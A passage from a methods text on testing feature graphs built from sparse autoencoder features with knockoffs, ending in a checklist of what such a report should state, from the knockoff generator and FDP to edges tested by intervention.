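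This test doesn't penalize false edges, so a graph with every possible edge would pass. Huang and Janson's conditional knockoffs also allow extra edges but no missing ones, so the test is useful for checking a list of edges between predictors before building the knockoffs. With SAE features, though, a rejection could come from missing edges or from non-Gaussian data.

### What to report

A report of a feature graph should state:

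- what an edge means, including the layers, the source of the text and the features that the test conditions on;
- the dictionary, and how the analyst chose and grouped its features;
- the number of documents in each set, and the number of tokens from each document;
- the knockoff generator and its accuracy in the swap check, with the standard error;
- the kinds of artificial target, the mean FDP with its standard error, the power and the share of empty lists;
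- the nominal level, whether the analyst chose it before or after seeing the results, and how many settings they tried;
- the number of knockoff runs and the method of combining them;
- the number of edges, and the smallest non-empty graph that the method could have returned;
- which edges, if any, the analyst tested by intervention.
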